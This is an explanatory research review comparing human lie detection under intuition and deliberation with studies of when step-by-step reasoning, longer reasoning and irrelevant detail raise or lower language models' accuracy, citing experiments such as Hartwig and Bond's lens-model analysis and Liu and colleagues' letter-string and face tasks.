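How much someone benefits from deliberating alone should depend on what they know about lying. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people whether liars use each of 17 verbal features more than truth-tellers, less, or equally. The features included contradictions, sensory details and spontaneous corrections. Earlier research had found ten of the features informative, but the participants as a group were right about only two of those ten, coherence and inconsistencies. They thought spontaneous corrections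 were a sign of lying, but truth-tellers make more of them.

Each participant then judged eight statements as video, audio or a transcript. Those with more accurate beliefs found true statements slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but they were no better at spotting lies. So knowing the right signs seems to help only a little. This study also did not vary how much participants deliberated. People may know that contradictions matter without checking for them, and more careful thought might help them apply what they know.

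One contrary finding comes from the 2010 dissertation *Intuition and its component parts in the heuristic processing of deception detection*, in which students who gave more weight to their intuition were more accurate in general. But the students rated their own use of intuition, so the more perceptive ones may have had more reason to trust it.

### Weak cues limit both

Intuition and deliberation have to work with the same evidence, and in most experiments there is not much of it. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, measured how far this limits accuracy. They used the lens model, a framework by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which judges infer something they cannot see, such as a lie, from cues they can see. Under a simplifying assumption, the model splits accuracy into three factors:

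accuracy = predictability of lies × predictability of verdicts × match

Each term is a correlation. Accuracy is the correlation between the judges' verdicts and whether the speakers were lying. The predictability of lies measures how well the best weighted combination of cues identifies liars, and the predictability of verdicts measures how well a combination of the same cues predicts the judges' verdicts. The match is the correlation between these two sets of predictions, and it is high when judges give the cues roughly the relative weights that best identify liars.

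Hartwig and Bond took the accuracy correlation of 0.21 from Bond and DePaulo's review. Their own meta-analyses put the predictability of lies at 0.36 and of verdicts at 0.63. These figures imply a match of 0.93:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The high match was surprising because many researchers had blamed poor lie detection on reliance on the wrong cues. Weighting the cues perfectly, with everything else unchanged, would raise judges' accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. Applying their present weights with perfect consistency would raise it to 0.33. Doing both would raise it to 0.36, the maximum for judges who rely on these cues. If scores are normally distributed and lies and truths are equally common, 0.36 corresponds to being right about 65% of the time.

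Deliberation could therefore help by making judges more consistent. It is unclear how much it would help, because verdicts can also be hard to predict when judges use cues that the researchers did not measure, and some of those cues may be useful.

The figure for the match depends on the assumption that lies and verdicts are related only through the measured cues. Hartwig and Bond estimate that if this assumption is as wrong for lie detection as for other kinds of judgement, the match would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Choosing the wrong cues would then matter more, but weak cues would still limit accuracy the most. In studies of other kinds of judgement, the available cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80, more than twice the figure for lies.

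The same research contains the best argument for intuition. In 51 of the 58 countries surveyed, averted eyes were the most commonly reported sign of lying. Yet eye contact correlates only weakly with people's actual verdicts (r = −0.15). People are much more likely to judge a speaker deceptive if the speaker seems incompetent or ambivalent, or gives an implausible account. Hartwig and Bond conclude that intuitions about lying are more accurate than explicit beliefs, and that people do not know which cues they use.

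Deliberation could therefore do harm by replacing those intuitions with the stereotype about averted eyes. If this lowered the match from 0.93 to 0.5, accuracy would fall from 0.21 to 0.11. This may have happened in Kassin and Fong's experiment, where training in the visual signs of lying made observers worse at detecting lies. But a judge who deliberates could instead check whether a story makes sense, which is among the more useful things to consider. Hartwig and Bond suggested that encouraging people to rely on intuition might improve accuracy, but they did not expect a substantial gain, because the cues would be as weak as before.

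The limit depends on the material. In half of the studies Hartwig and Bond analysed, the predictability of lies fell between 0.24 and 0.65. An interviewer can also create stronger cues. In one experiment they describe, both liars and truth-tellers had touched a briefcase, and the liars had then stolen a wallet from it. When interviewers revealed at the start that they had found fingerprints on the briefcase, the liars came up with innocent explanations, and observers could not tell them from truth-tellers. When interviewers held this back and asked whether the suspect had seen or touched a briefcase, liars often gave denials that contradicted the evidence. Interviewers must plan this approach carefully, but they do so before the suspect makes a statement, not while judging it.

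### How much difference could remain

The human experiments do not establish that intuition beats deliberation. Moi and Shanks provide the best estimates of any difference, but these are imprecise. In their two experiments combined, people who deliberated had an average d-prime about 0.12 lower than people who were distracted (95% confidence interval from 0.40 lower to 0.16 higher). Even the smallest advantage that Reinhard and colleagues reported would be about 0.5 on this scale, so an effect as large as theirs is unlikely. Deliberators also scored about 0.14 lower than people who judged immediately, with a similarly wide interval.

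For judges who are close to chance, the interval for the effect of deliberation, compared with distraction, runs from about eight percentage points worse to three points better. Unaided judges are about four points better than chance, so these data are consistent with deliberation removing most of their ability or nearly doubling it. Moi and Shanks had about 600 verdicts in each condition, roughly a quarter of the number needed to detect such a loss reliably.

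Moi and Shanks's participants also had to deliberate from memory, with only a photograph of each speaker to help them keep eight strangers' holiday stories apart. Moi and Shanks suggest that this burden may be why three minutes of thought helped so little. A person with a transcript can check whether the dates agree or whether an answer avoids the question. Deliberation is more useful under those conditions, but the experiments on distraction did not test them.

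## On which tasks does step-by-step reasoning make language models less accurate?

Researchers have often compared a language model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought, but rarely on tasks that involve lies. On tasks that don't, step-by-step reasoning greatly improves accuracy in mathematics and formal logic, has little effect in most other areas, and greatly reduces accuracy in a few cases.

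Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, pooled 1,218 comparisons from 110 conference papers. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. One exception relevant to lie detection was that reasoning helped moderately with murder mysteries, where the solver has to work out who had the motive, means and opportunity. These were 2024 models that reasoned because a prompt asked them to, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

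Step-by-step reasoning can make models much less accurate on particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. To find such tasks, Liu, Geng and colleagues (*Mind Your Step (by Step)*, 2024) chose six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that verbal thinking makes people perform worse. They built larger versions to test models, and reasoning consistently reduced accuracy on three of the six.

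### Letter strings with a hidden grammar

In the first task, a model sees 15 strings of letters and must decide whether a new string follows the same hidden rules. The rules form a finite-state grammar, which works like a map of one-way streets, each labelled with a letter. Any route from entrance to exit spells a valid string. Liu and colleagues made each invalid string by changing one letter of a valid one. People can learn to recognise valid strings without being able to explain how, and in some studies they do worse when experimenters tell them to look for rules.

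In one problem, the 15 examples included FDMQUQC, FDQXDC, DGUMQR and DGBDC, and the new string was DGBDQC. The new string is valid, and a good hint is that every pair of neighbouring letters in it also occurs in the examples. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, wrote that all the examples had seven letters and rejected the new string for having six. Only six of the examples had seven letters, and five had six letters. A length rule is easier to put in a sentence than a table of which letters tend to follow which.

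Liu and colleagues gave nine models problems of this kind, drawn from 4,400 problems based on 100 grammars. Half the new strings were valid, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for five of the models:

| | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
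| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning did not make Claude 3.5 Sonnet less accurate, but with or without it, Sonnet was less accurate than Claude 3 Opus was when answering directly. Three smaller or older Llama models lost about two points each when they reasoned step by step.

The ninth model was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored 57.7% on a subset of 440 problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on them by answering directly. Liu and colleagues compared two different models because they could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning. But they also report that GPT-4o scored 62.5% with a chain of thought on 440 problems where it scored 94.0% answering directly, so most of the gap appears even when the model stays the same.

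Better instructions helped only a little. GPT-4o reached 68.4% accuracy when Liu and colleagues told it to look for pairs of neighbouring letters, a sensible strategy for this task. Step-by-step reasoning still lowered accuracy on simpler grammars, until the grammar was so simple that GPT-4o got everything right with or without such reasoning.

Some of the loss could come from a shift in threshold, since a model that invents false rules will reject valid strings. But to explain the whole loss, the shift would have to be extreme. If GPT-4o's direct errors were evenly split between valid and invalid strings, its d-prime was about 2.3. To score 64.4% with the same d-prime, it would have to reject about 71% of the valid strings while accepting almost none of the invalid ones. Liu and colleagues give overall accuracy, which isn't enough to tell whether the threshold shifted. A threshold shift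 looks likely in another case. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that where thinking lowered accuracy on a yes-or-no question about symmetrical silhouettes, the pattern of errors was consistent with such a shift.

### Faces, and rules with exceptions

The second task adapts the face-recognition experiments on verbal overshadowing. A model sees a photograph of a face and picks the same person out of five other photographs, all of people who fit the same description of age, hair, eye colour and other features. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse with a chain of thought, although one drop was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% for GPT-4o, from 44.0% to 29.6% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 97.8% to 94.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

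Chain-of-thought reasoning reduced GPT-4o's accuracy more when the five faces had different descriptions than when they shared one. In a smaller test with 100 sets of differently described faces, the model scored 61% when answering directly and 32% with a chain of thought. If the only problem were that words cannot distinguish faces that share a description, the loss should have shrunk, because the model could rule out most of these faces by hair colour or age. Something else about the reasoning must be reducing accuracy, at least in that test. The original photograph also stays in the model's input, so this is not the kind of memory loss that psychologists have proposed for people.

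In the third task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drives on glaciers or in jungles, predicted the class 80% of the time. Each vehicle had a unique number plate, so a model could instead memorise the answers. After each guess, the model was told whether it was right. It repeated the list until it made no mistakes, up to a limit of 15 passes. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when answering directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.3 and 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus needed 2.4 and 5.5.

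With a chain of thought, GPT-4o continued to sort only about eight vehicles out of ten correctly, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. Reasoning lowered its accuracy because it kept reasoning about climates when the answers were already in its input. When the prompt told GPT-4o to focus on the number plate and check whether it had seen it before, it sorted every vehicle correctly on the second pass, with or without a chain of thought.

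### Where the parallel with people breaks down

On the other three tasks, thinking harms people but had mixed effects on models.

One task was to spot contradictions. A model reads a conditional statement, such as "if it is raining, the street is always wet", followed by either "it is raining, but the street is not wet" or just "the street is not wet". Only the first contradicts the conditional. People become worse at spotting the contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true. On one set of sentences, however, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2%, barely better than guessing, to 93.9%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models differed from people because models are trained on a lot of formal logic, while the psychologists had deliberately recruited people without such expertise. On the same sentences, chain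 of thought lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best direct score, from 73.2% to 68.2%, and that of Claude 3 Opus by about four points.

The second was a spatial puzzle about tilting cups of water, which people solve better by imagining the movement than by talking it through. Step-by-step reasoning made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of any of five models. Liu and colleagues think this is because models have no experience of movement to draw on, so reasoning in words doesn't keep them from using a better method. With only 100 puzzles, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

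The third task resembled Dijksterhuis's experiment with cars. Models chose the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10 to 14 points with a chain of thought, depending on how close the options were. GPT-4o changed little except on the easiest choices, where it gained seven points. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it often failed to give an answer. A model can go back to each statement and add up the advantages, whereas people have to keep them all in mind. Adding up advantages also suited this task unusually well, since Liu and colleagues had defined the best apartment by adding up GPT-4o's ratings of the statements.

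Human failures are a useful but unreliable guide to model failures. Liu and colleagues compared 50 results from their six tasks with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' data. In 100,000 random samples of 50 from the older data, none had an average accuracy loss as large as that of the 50 new results. But those 50 results are not independent, since they come from only six tasks and models tend to fail on the same ones, so the comparison is less conclusive than it sounds.

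### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the six tasks on 2026 models. For the letter strings, the closest experiment is in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025), which tested models including GPT-5 on strings from small random grammars. Every language model did worse than a simple program that looks up what followed the last few letters when they appeared before. But the main results use each model's better score from two prompts, one with a chain of thought and one without, so they show that hidden letter patterns remained hard but not that reasoning made them harder.

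In newer results, step-by-step reasoning mostly improves accuracy slightly on ordinary language tasks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared the same models with thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 95.5% to 98.8% on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. It corrected 38 answers and made three correct answers wrong. Claude Opus 4 gained 2.5 points, almost entirely on logical reasoning questions rather than reading comprehension.

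Classifying texts is closer to lie detection in form. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested ten models on sorting news and questions by topic and on recognising sentiment and sarcasm. A plain chain of thought typically raised large models' scores by one to three points, while more elaborate methods, such as exploring a tree of alternative thoughts, often didn't help or lowered scores. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when models chose among fine-grained emotions, but had mixed effects on simpler sentiment labels. In a larger study, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks using medical records and other clinical text. With a chain of thought, 86.3% of the models did consistently worse, though the more capable models lost relatively little.

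Step-by-step reasoning still made some models less accurate in 2026, but the losses tend to be confined to particular tasks and models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) found that extended thinking improved GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points on 100 brainteasers, but lowered GPT-5.4's score on questions about negation and exceptions by 13.3 points. That category has only five questions, and the drop seems to amount to two answers out of 15, so it is weak evidence of a general problem with exceptions. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way a symbol on an eye chart was pointing. Grok and Gemini did poorly without thinking and much better with it, while GPT was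 the best model when thinking was off.

Unless someone can say in advance which tasks depend on recognising patterns, almost any result can fit the popular explanation that reasoning helps with computation and can hurt with pattern recognition. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses this explanation to account for why thinking models won on four of six benchmarks but lost on LogiQA2. However, LogiQA2 tests logical reasoning, much like the part of the law school test on which thinking helped.

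Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, predicted in advance that if reasoning disrupts statistical associations in general, it should weaken both stereotypes and harmless associations, such as the slightly negative connotation of "cause", which often appears near words like "damage". They asked models to pair words, for instance by assigning "Ben" or "Julia" to words about careers and families, and scored the answers from −1 to 1, with 1 the most stereotyped. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18 but hardly changed Gemini's or Llama's. It did not produce a corresponding reduction in the harmless associations. So reasoning does not weaken all the statistical associations a model has learned, and its effect may depend more on whether the model has also learned explicit views on the subject,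 as models have about stereotypes.

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found another large loss by comparing different models on how well they inferred hidden rules from records of games. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, and their reasoning counterparts less than 25%. But the DeepSeek comparison set a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 against the far larger V3, so model size may explain part of the gap. Comparing one model with and without thinking can instead make reasoning look better than it is. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little sign that thinking harms Qwen3 models on simple questions, but it also suggests that adding a thinking mode may have made their direct answers worse.

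### How lie detection compares

None of Liu and colleagues' six tasks involved lies, so any lesson for deception detection is an inference from how similar the tasks are.

The letter strings look like the most worrying parallel to deception detection. Hartwig and Bond found that individual signs of lying are weak, so a judge has to combine many of them, just as a string's validity depends on many small regularities. A model that reasons step by step might instead use a rule that is easy to state but wrong, such as "liars correct themselves", much as GPT-4o did with its seven-letter rule.

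But the grammar task differs from deception detection in two important ways. First, the model in the grammar task has 15 examples to compare each string with, while a model judging a hotel review usually has no labelled reviews. This probably matters, because *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that the advantage of answering directly grows with the number of examples in the prompt. Second, GPT-4o classified 87.5% of the strings correctly when it answered directly, so its accuracy could fall much further than that of a judge of lies who starts near 54%.

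I think the vehicle task is less like lie detection than it seems, even though every known sign of lying also has many exceptions. Reasoning did badly because the model kept applying an 80% rule when it could have memorised each vehicle, and nobody can memorise the answer for a statement they have never seen. With new vehicles and no informative number plates, following the 80% rule would be the best available strategy. GPT-4o did better with a chain of thought on its first pass through the list, before it had seen any of the vehicles, which is the part of the task most like judging a new statement.

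Checking a statement for contradictions is the clearest case where reasoning should help. Inconsistencies are among the signs that help separate lies from truths, and a model can look for them by comparing one sentence with another. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that models learn to reason in steps when each step depends on only a small amount of the preceding text. Spotting a contradiction between two dates requires only the sentences that contain them, whereas an overall sense that a review sounds fake depends on much more of the text. The murder mysteries also fit this account, since a judge can consider in turn whether a speaker had a reason to lie and the opportunity to do what they deny.

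Contradictions are an imperfect sign of lying, because honest people misremember and careful liars can tell consistent stories. The apartment task is also limited as a model for lie detection. Adding up the evidence works only if the judge knows roughly how much weight to give each piece, and people's explicit beliefs about liars, which models learn from, are often wrong.

If these comparisons hold, reasoning should help models detect lies most in long statements with checkable facts, such as an alibi with times and places. It should help least, and may reduce accuracy, on short texts with nothing to check, such as an invented hotel review, where the only evidence is a faint difference in style.

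## Does longer reasoning draw models toward irrelevant detail?

A long statement gives a judge more facts to check, but also more details that have no bearing on whether the speaker is lying. Irrelevant details that look relevant are called distractors. If a model spends its extra reasoning on distractors, reasoning could lower accuracy on long statements, where it otherwise seems most likely to help. Researchers have tested for this effect with counting questions, grade predictions and exams, but not with lies.

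### Counting a cat and a dog

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, wrote simple counting questions that included irrelevant details. A typical question begins "You have a cat and a dog" and ends by asking how many animals there are. In between are one to five distractors, such as a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. In a second version, the distractors were snippets of Python code. Each version had 2,500 questions, and the answer was always two.

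The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways. The assigned condition controlled how much the model reasoned, either through words like "think harder" or "ultrathink" and a token budget, or through the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. The natural condition did not mention length, and instead collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

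| | Number distractors, assigned length | Number distractors, natural length | Code distractors, assigned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fell by a similar amount | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors | No significant change |
| OpenAI o3 | Fairly stable | Slight fall | Rose |

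On the number distractors, o3 may have been steadier partly because it wrote less than the other two models. When models failed, they often started their written reasoning with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is a sensible habit on most exam questions.

Familiar wording could also mislead the models. In another set of questions, Gema and colleagues imitated famous puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one. The models often recognised the birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution. Adding unrelated distractors tended to make the models more accurate, especially o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

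Longer reasoning did no such harm on ordinary arithmetic. Accuracy stayed high on four standard sets of problems, including one with deliberate distractions. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced that set, which adds irrelevant sentences to school mathematics questions. Those sentences had sharply reduced the accuracy of 2023 models. Irrelevant detail alone is therefore not enough to make longer reasoning harmful. Gema and colleagues were looking for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, so their results show that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

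### Predicting grades from habits

The grade-prediction task in the same study is closer to lie detection, because the model has to weigh several imperfect cues. Gema and colleagues gave models the study hours, sleep, stress and other habits of 500 real students, and asked the models to predict each student's grade from 0 to 10. Study hours correlated with the actual grades at 0.73, while several of the other habits had little or no correlation with them.

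Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave most weight to hours of study. As its assigned reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with more assigned reasoning, but Qwen3-32B improved and several other models showed no clear trend. When no reasoning length was assigned, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse as their reasoning grew longer.

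When the prompt included worked examples, in this case 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model's predictions improved, and only o3-mini's still got worse with longer reasoning. The models looked for the most similar students and used their grades as a guide.

A plausible sentence about how stress affects grades or how liars correct themselves is easy to write, but it doesn't show how much weight the cue deserves. The examples provided that information for grades, but a judge of lies usually has no such examples. Cues to lying are also weaker. The best combination in Hartwig and Bond's analysis had only about half the correlation with lying that study hours had with grades.

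### Misleading documents

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested distractors on a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment (including social bias), and customer service with software tools. Each of its 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: alone, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with misleading text that resembles the question but does not help answer it.

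Lee and colleagues averaged the eleven scores with the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's lowest scores. With the ordinary mean, the drop for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is smaller but still large.

| Added material | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| Random documents | 70.8 | 74.2 |
| Unrelated chat history | 62.5 | 67.3 |
| Misleading distractor | 48.0 | 57.0 |

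Misleading distractors lowered Gemini's scores much more on some tasks than on others. Its score on competition mathematics fell from 87.7 to 83.2, but its score on retail customer service fell from 74.8 to 25.2. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the score fell from 84 to 33.

These figures show that distractors harm reasoning models, but they don't establish that reasoning causes the harm. Lee and colleagues tested seven models, all of them reasoning models, and set reasoning effort to high wherever they could. A model that answered without reasoning first might have done just as badly.

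The study used the natural-length method of Gema and colleagues to examine length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two datasets and more accurate on two others. With misleading distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset and for every model in the analysis. Models also wrote more and made more mistakes when the distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were not simply writing more because they had more to read.

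Lee and colleagues then tried to train the problem away in three open-weight models, using reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good outputs. One version rewarded only correct final answers. The other added what they call a Rationale-Aware Reward, or RARE, which the model earned by quoting or paraphrasing the useful information in a marked part of its reasoning. These are the average scores with misleading distractors:

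| | No extra training | Reward for answers | Reward for answers plus RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE added about two points in each case. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers. RARE would also be hard to use for lie detection, because the training data must identify the useful information in each text. Researchers may know that a statement is a lie without knowing which parts of it, if any, reveal the lie.

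### Confusion can also make reasoning longer

When a model chooses how long to reason, comparing its long and short answers cannot separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of confusion. Confusion can make a model both write more and make more mistakes, so long answers can be less accurate even if the extra reasoning helps.

Long reasoning can help a model even when its long answers are less accurate than its short ones. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times. In 60 attempts it reaches the answer immediately, writes 50 words and is right every time. In the other 40 it starts calculating probabilities, writes 1,000 words and is right 20 times, or 50% of the time. If it had stopped after 50 words in those 40 attempts, it might have been right only 10 times, and its overall accuracy would have been 70% instead of 80%.

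Wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, describes this as a common finding. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors in theory of mind tests cluster among the longest responses. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found the same on reasoning problems and interpreted it as a sign that harder problems need more exploration.

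Differences in question difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each answer with the length of correct answers to the same question. On questions that the model sometimes got right, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct answer, or slightly shorter. Much shorter and much longer answers were less accurate. Length made little difference on questions that were very easy or very hard for the model. However, a model can be more confused in one attempt than in another, which might make its answer both longer and less accurate.

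The objection applies to the length analysis in NoisyBench and to DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%. R1 fell this much only at natural length, as we would expect if confusion was making its reasoning longer. Gema and colleagues found a similar pattern on logic puzzles, where longer reasoning was linked to lower accuracy more consistently at natural length than at assigned length.

Claude Opus 4's results are stronger evidence because its accuracy also fell when Gema and colleagues assigned the reasoning budget. The model's confusion about a question cannot have determined that budget, although the models followed their budgets only loosely. Telling a model to "ultrathink" about a trivial question may also suggest that the question has a catch, so the instruction may have caused some of the errors. Whatever the mechanism, asking Opus 4 for more reasoning made it less accurate, which is useful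 to know when choosing a setting.

### Losing a correct answer

Another way to avoid the objection is to compare stages of the same attempt. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut off each model's reasoning after every step and made it answer at that point. They call overthinking harmful when a model has the right answer at some stage but continues reasoning and ends with a wrong one, and verbose when it continues but keeps the right answer.

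Most of their models worked with images, but they also tested two on text, using GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 on GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1 on GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 on AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
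| InternS1 on AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

Qwen3 reached the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one on 22.1% of the GPQA questions. Full reasoning still worked far better than no reasoning.

The last column exaggerates what better stopping could achieve, because nobody can stop at the first correct answer without already knowing it. The column also counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed independently at five points on a four-option question would be right at least once 76% of the time, and Qwen3 averaged about 125 steps per GPQA question. Luck is a less likely explanation on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, but the competition has only 30 questions a year. Caldarella and colleagues also point out that harmful overthinking in their image models was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). If random guessing were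 the main cause, the pattern should be the reverse.

Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping the image models early with a rule that needs no answer key. When the models stopped once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. When they stopped after two unchanged steps, it fell to 63.2%. Although the later reasoning spoiled some correct answers, it must therefore have corrected more wrong ones.

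Overthinking also causes errors other than distraction. In the image models, most errors came from misreading the picture or from faulty logic, and few came from miscalculation. The faulty logic included irrelevant detours, but also contradictions and unjustified changes of answer. In one case that did not depend on a distractor, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring after explaining that herring would increase.

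Switching reasoning on and off also shows large gains and occasional losses. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics problems from the Korean college entrance exam, and reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 8.8% to 93.2%. But on 204 of the easier problems, three open-weight models got some wrong with reasoning that they usually got right without it: 4 problems for GPT-OSS-120B, 7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 11 for Qwen3-VL-32B. In some of these cases, the model abandoned a textbook method for a more elaborate one. Some of the model families tested have separately trained reasoning versions, so these losses may not come only from the reasoning.

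### Assigned effort in newer models

In 2026, several groups ran newer models at different levels of reasoning effort. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant text most directly in *When to Stop Asking* (2026). They gave models two incomplete patient descriptions and asked which contained enough information to settle a clinical score. For instance, one stroke risk score classes anyone with two or more points as high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two, so the missing facts cannot change the classification.

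GPT-5.5 chose the wrong patient 34.2% of the time without reasoning. When Watanabe and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to the correct description, such as a note about allergies, the error rate rose to 47.5%. When they added it to the wrong description, the rate fell to 26.7%, so the sentence made the model less likely to choose whichever description contained it. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 made errors 1.7% of the time without the sentence and 2.5% with it in either description. Reasoning also greatly reduced the influence of irrelevant sentences on Claude Opus 4.5.

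The results differed when Watanabe and colleagues added a relevant fact, one that counted toward the score but did not change whether the description was sufficient. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5's error rate was 16.7 points higher when this fact was in the wrong description than when it was in the right one. With high reasoning effort, the gap was 19.2 points, even though the model's basic error rate had fallen from 42.5% to 12.5%. For GPT-5.5, the gap shrank from 29.2 points to 3.3.

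The second result may matter more for judging lies. Much of what a witness says is relevant without being decisive, such as where they were standing or what the weather was like. A model could learn to ignore a remark about allergies and still give too much weight to the number of relevant details in a story.

False claims are more dangerous than irrelevant ones, and the effect of reasoning on them depended on the model. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each medical exam question. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the false sentence better, but Google's Gemini 3.1 models resisted it less. When the prompt also contained a true sentence supporting the right answer and false ones supporting all the others, average accuracy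 was 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions, so the models seem to have struggled most when the added text supported only one answer.

On tasks without deliberate distractors, more reasoning effort mostly helped newer models or made no clear difference. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested AI agents that operate computers. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 53 tasks that it had failed at low effort, and failed 11 that it had completed. For Claude Opus 5, the numbers were 33 and 23, a difference that is not statistically significant. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

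Forecasting may be the closest of these tasks to lie detection, because a forecaster also has to combine many uncertain cues. *FutureSim* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 predicted world events more accurately as effort increased, up to the second-highest setting. But it used its tools much more at that setting, so it may have improved by gathering more evidence rather than by weighing it better.

Average accuracy can also hide the effect of irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before exam questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one exam fell by an average of only 2.1 points, but it fell by 26.2 points on the tenth of questions where the added words did the most harm. Its accuracy on other questions rose. More reasoning only partly stabilized the answers. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found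 that irrelevant context barely changed the average performance of most models that judge whether text is safe, but that average could hide similar changes in individual verdicts.

None of these experiments repeated the counting questions, so it is unclear whether newer models would still fail on them. But the failures that Gema and colleagues found in 2025 do not seem to be a general consequence of longer reasoning.

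### How worthless cues dilute a useful one

A judge could also lose accuracy by giving useless cues the same weight as useful ones, even without fixating on any one wrong detail.

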